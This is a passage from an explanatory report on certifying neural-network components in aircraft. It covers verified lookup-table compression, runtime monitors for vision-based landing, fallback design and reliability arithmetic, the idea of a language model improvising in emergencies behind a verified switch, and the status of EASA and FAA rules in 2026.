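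The guarantee applies only at the grid points. The program rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point before looking up the answer, and the study doesn't show that this answer is right for every situation in between. Earlier work on the same idea verified whole regions between points, but only for a narrower set of situations. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the original table, so the program will repeat any mistakes in that table.

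The memory savings are less impressive than they look. Christensen and colleagues compare their results with a four-gigabyte table for the full ACAS X system, but their systems are much simpler. The turning system, for example, assumes both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. A plain list of the advice at every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 megabytes for turns and 35 for climbs and descents, which is less than their safety nets use. Better storage could shrink the larger safety net to an estimated 20 megabytes, and the method may save memory for the full system, which covers far more situations.

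Engineers also can't use a safety net for the sign detector, because nobody has a table of the right answer for every possible image. The method works where engineers already know all the answers and need to compress them. They can therefore use it to certify a compact copy of rule-based automation, but not to verify a network they trained because they had no rules to give it.

### Detection, switching and fallback

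If engineers cannot show beforehand that a network is always right, they can check it during the flight. A runtime monitor has to detect a problem, switch control away from the faulty component, and start a safe fallback. The Air Force's ground-collision system monitors a human pilot in the same way.

Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that detects faulty estimates in vision-based landing. Their network estimates where the runway's corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. A conventional program then calculates the aircraft position that best fits the four corners, works out where the corners should appear from that position, and compares them with the network's estimates. If the mismatch is too large for the estimated uncertainty, the monitor rejects the image. In a test on 1,261 images, the researchers shifted the far end of the runway by 184 metres, and the mismatch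 clearly separated these false estimates from normal ones.

The monitor has only two spare measurements for checking, because four corners give eight measurements and the aircraft's position and orientation account for six unknowns. An error produces no mismatch if the corners still fit a possible position. For example, if the network detected a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners could fit the wrong position perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor gets worse as errors become more correlated, and that it cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. They also cropped every image around a runway beforehand, so they did not test what happens when no runway is in view.

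The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still works, but not so readily that it interrupts good landings. If it wrongly rejected one good image in 1,000, at 30 images a second, it would raise a false alarm about every 33 seconds. Requiring several rejections in a row would prevent most of these false alarms but would also delay the response to a real fault.

The sign detector has an easy fallback, because an aircraft on a taxiway can stop. A landing aircraft can abandon the approach and climb away if its engines work and it has enough fuel, but it must have another way to land. If fog or a failed camera caused it to abandon the approach, a second attempt with the same camera may fail too.

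### What a monitor adds

Suppose a component makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one error in 1,000. Together they produce an unsafe event at a rate of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour,}$$

or once in ten million hours, if the two fail independently. If one in 100 of the component's errors comes from a condition that also blinds the monitor, such as low sun, the rate rises to about one in 900,000 hours. To stay even within twice the original figure, no more than about one error in 1,000 could have such a shared cause. A monitor that uses a different sensor, such as a radio altimeter, is therefore worth more than one that checks the same image in a cleverer way.

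The monitor's miss rate is also hard to confirm. To show with 95 percent confidence that the monitor misses no more than one error in 1,000, engineers need to see it catch about 3,000 genuine errors in a row. If the component makes one error per 10,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours, as long as testing the component and monitor together. Engineers can create artificial errors, as Valentin and colleagues did, but the result then applies only to the kinds of error they thought of creating.

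A monitor helps mainly because it is simple. Engineers can specify a short monitoring program and prove it correct as they would any other flight software, without proving anything about the network. They need only show that the monitor detects every approach to a limit and that the fallback is safe from there. This works well for limits they can measure directly, such as height above the ground, and less well for detecting that the network has misread an image.

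### When no safe action exists

A monitor can only switch to an action that somebody specified in advance. Stopping is nearly always acceptable for the sign detector, but a flying aircraft has no equivalent action. It can climb away, hold, divert or land, and each of these depends on something that may be unavailable in an emergency.

After US Airways 1549 lost both engines, a monitor that allowed only runway landings might have rejected every remaining option, including the river. After United 232 lost its hydraulics, a monitor could easily have detected that the controls were not responding, but the normal autopilot would have been useless as a fallback. In such cases, detecting the problem helps only if the aircraft also has a response that works.

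Designers can add fallbacks for these losses, such as a glide planner or engine-only control, and rank the limits so that the software breaks the least important one first. For example, it could accept a landing away from an airport before accepting a stall. These measures increase the number of emergencies a verified system can survive, but they don't guarantee that one of the actions will suit an emergency nobody foresaw.

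Some limits remain useful even then. In nearly every emergency, the aircraft should still avoid stalling or hitting terrain. A monitor could enforce these limits on a component that was improvising and so prevent some of its worst mistakes, but it could not show that the improvised plan would work. Damage may also change the limits themselves, for example by bending a wing so that it stalls at a different speed.

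### Extending the method to a general-purpose model

Most of this evidence would be very hard to produce for a large language model. Its operating domain includes almost anything that people can write or photograph, so engineers can't list the combinations to cover. Christensen and colleagues note that, according to EASA's guidance, theoretical limits on generalisation error are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. Formal solvers struggled with 300 switching units. Nobody has a table of correct responses to compare the model with.

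A monitor is more promising because it doesn't need to analyse the model. Suppose a verified program lists the airports the aircraft can reach and land at with its current damage, and the model chooses one based on the weather, a sick passenger's condition and messages from the ground. If the list is right, the aircraft can land at whichever airport the model chooses. Engineers could approve this system without proving that the model chooses well, although the passenger could still die if it chooses an airport far from a hospital.

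But this restriction removes much of the reason for wanting general intelligence. If the model can choose only from a list, it can't land on a river that isn't on the list. Its judgement improves decisions that rules could have handled adequately, but it still can't solve emergencies that nobody foresaw.

The alternative is to let the model improvise only after every specified option has failed. Engineers then have to prove that the model would save more flights than it would crash after being activated by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an emergency occurs once in ten million hours, that the aircraft would otherwise always crash, and that the model saves half of these flights. It then saves one flight every 20 million hours. If the system also activates the model by mistake on sound aircraft, and the model crashes one in ten of those, one mistaken activation every two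 million hours is enough to cancel the benefit.

Engineers would therefore mainly have to prove that the switch almost never activates the model by mistake. The switch could be a conventional program that tests whether any runway is within reach and whether the controls respond. About six million hours without a mistaken activation would show with 95 percent confidence that the switch meets the required rate. Those hours could come from airliners on which the switch only records its decisions. The model could remain unproven, as long as it did better than no response.

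A learned model that gets control only when no specified option is available would not rescue an aircraft whose software wrongly classified an option as still available. False sensor data can cause this error. The arrangement also can't make up for weak automation elsewhere, because it adds safety only if the specified options already handle nearly every flight as well as pilots do.

### The rules in October 2026

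EASA assigns AI systems levels based on how much they leave to people. These levels are separate from the software levels A to E. In a paper for ICAO, EASA describes Level 1 as assistance to a person and Level 2 as cooperation, in which the system can act under human oversight. Level 3, advanced automation, covers systems that operate with little or no real-time human intervention. An aircraft that flew itself without pilots would generally be Level 3.

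| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | General framework for trustworthy AI, covering assistance and human-AI teaming | Proposal of November 2025 |
| EASA's concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds advanced automation and more types of AI | Draft of June 2026; comments closed on 12 August |
| FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance | Principles and planned work | Published in 2024; not a set of certification requirements |
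| ARP6983/ED-324 | Development process for aircraft systems with learned components | Still forthcoming in 2026 |

AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes EASA's November proposal as the agency's first regulatory proposal on AI. According to Unmanned Airspace, it gives technical guidance in line with the European Union's AI Act, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular parts of aviation. A manufacturer would therefore not learn how to certify an autopilot from the November text alone, and the text does not cover replacing the crew.

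The concept paper is broader but has less legal force. Its Level 3 includes operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules. EASA still has to consolidate the draft after the consultation, and even the final version would be guidance on what future rules may require.

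In its roadmap, the FAA favours introducing AI step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning afterwards. The roadmap does not set an acceptable error rate or specify which proofs a developer must supply.

ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the American and European standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE, would give developers a common process that regulators could recognise. But the draft guidance that Valot and colleagues described covers failure conditions only up to "major". Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, to be compatible with existing processes up to software Level C, but consider the standard methods insufficient above that level. A network that lands an aircraft with no pilot on board would need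 Level A, and none of these documents yet gives manufacturers an approved way to reach it.
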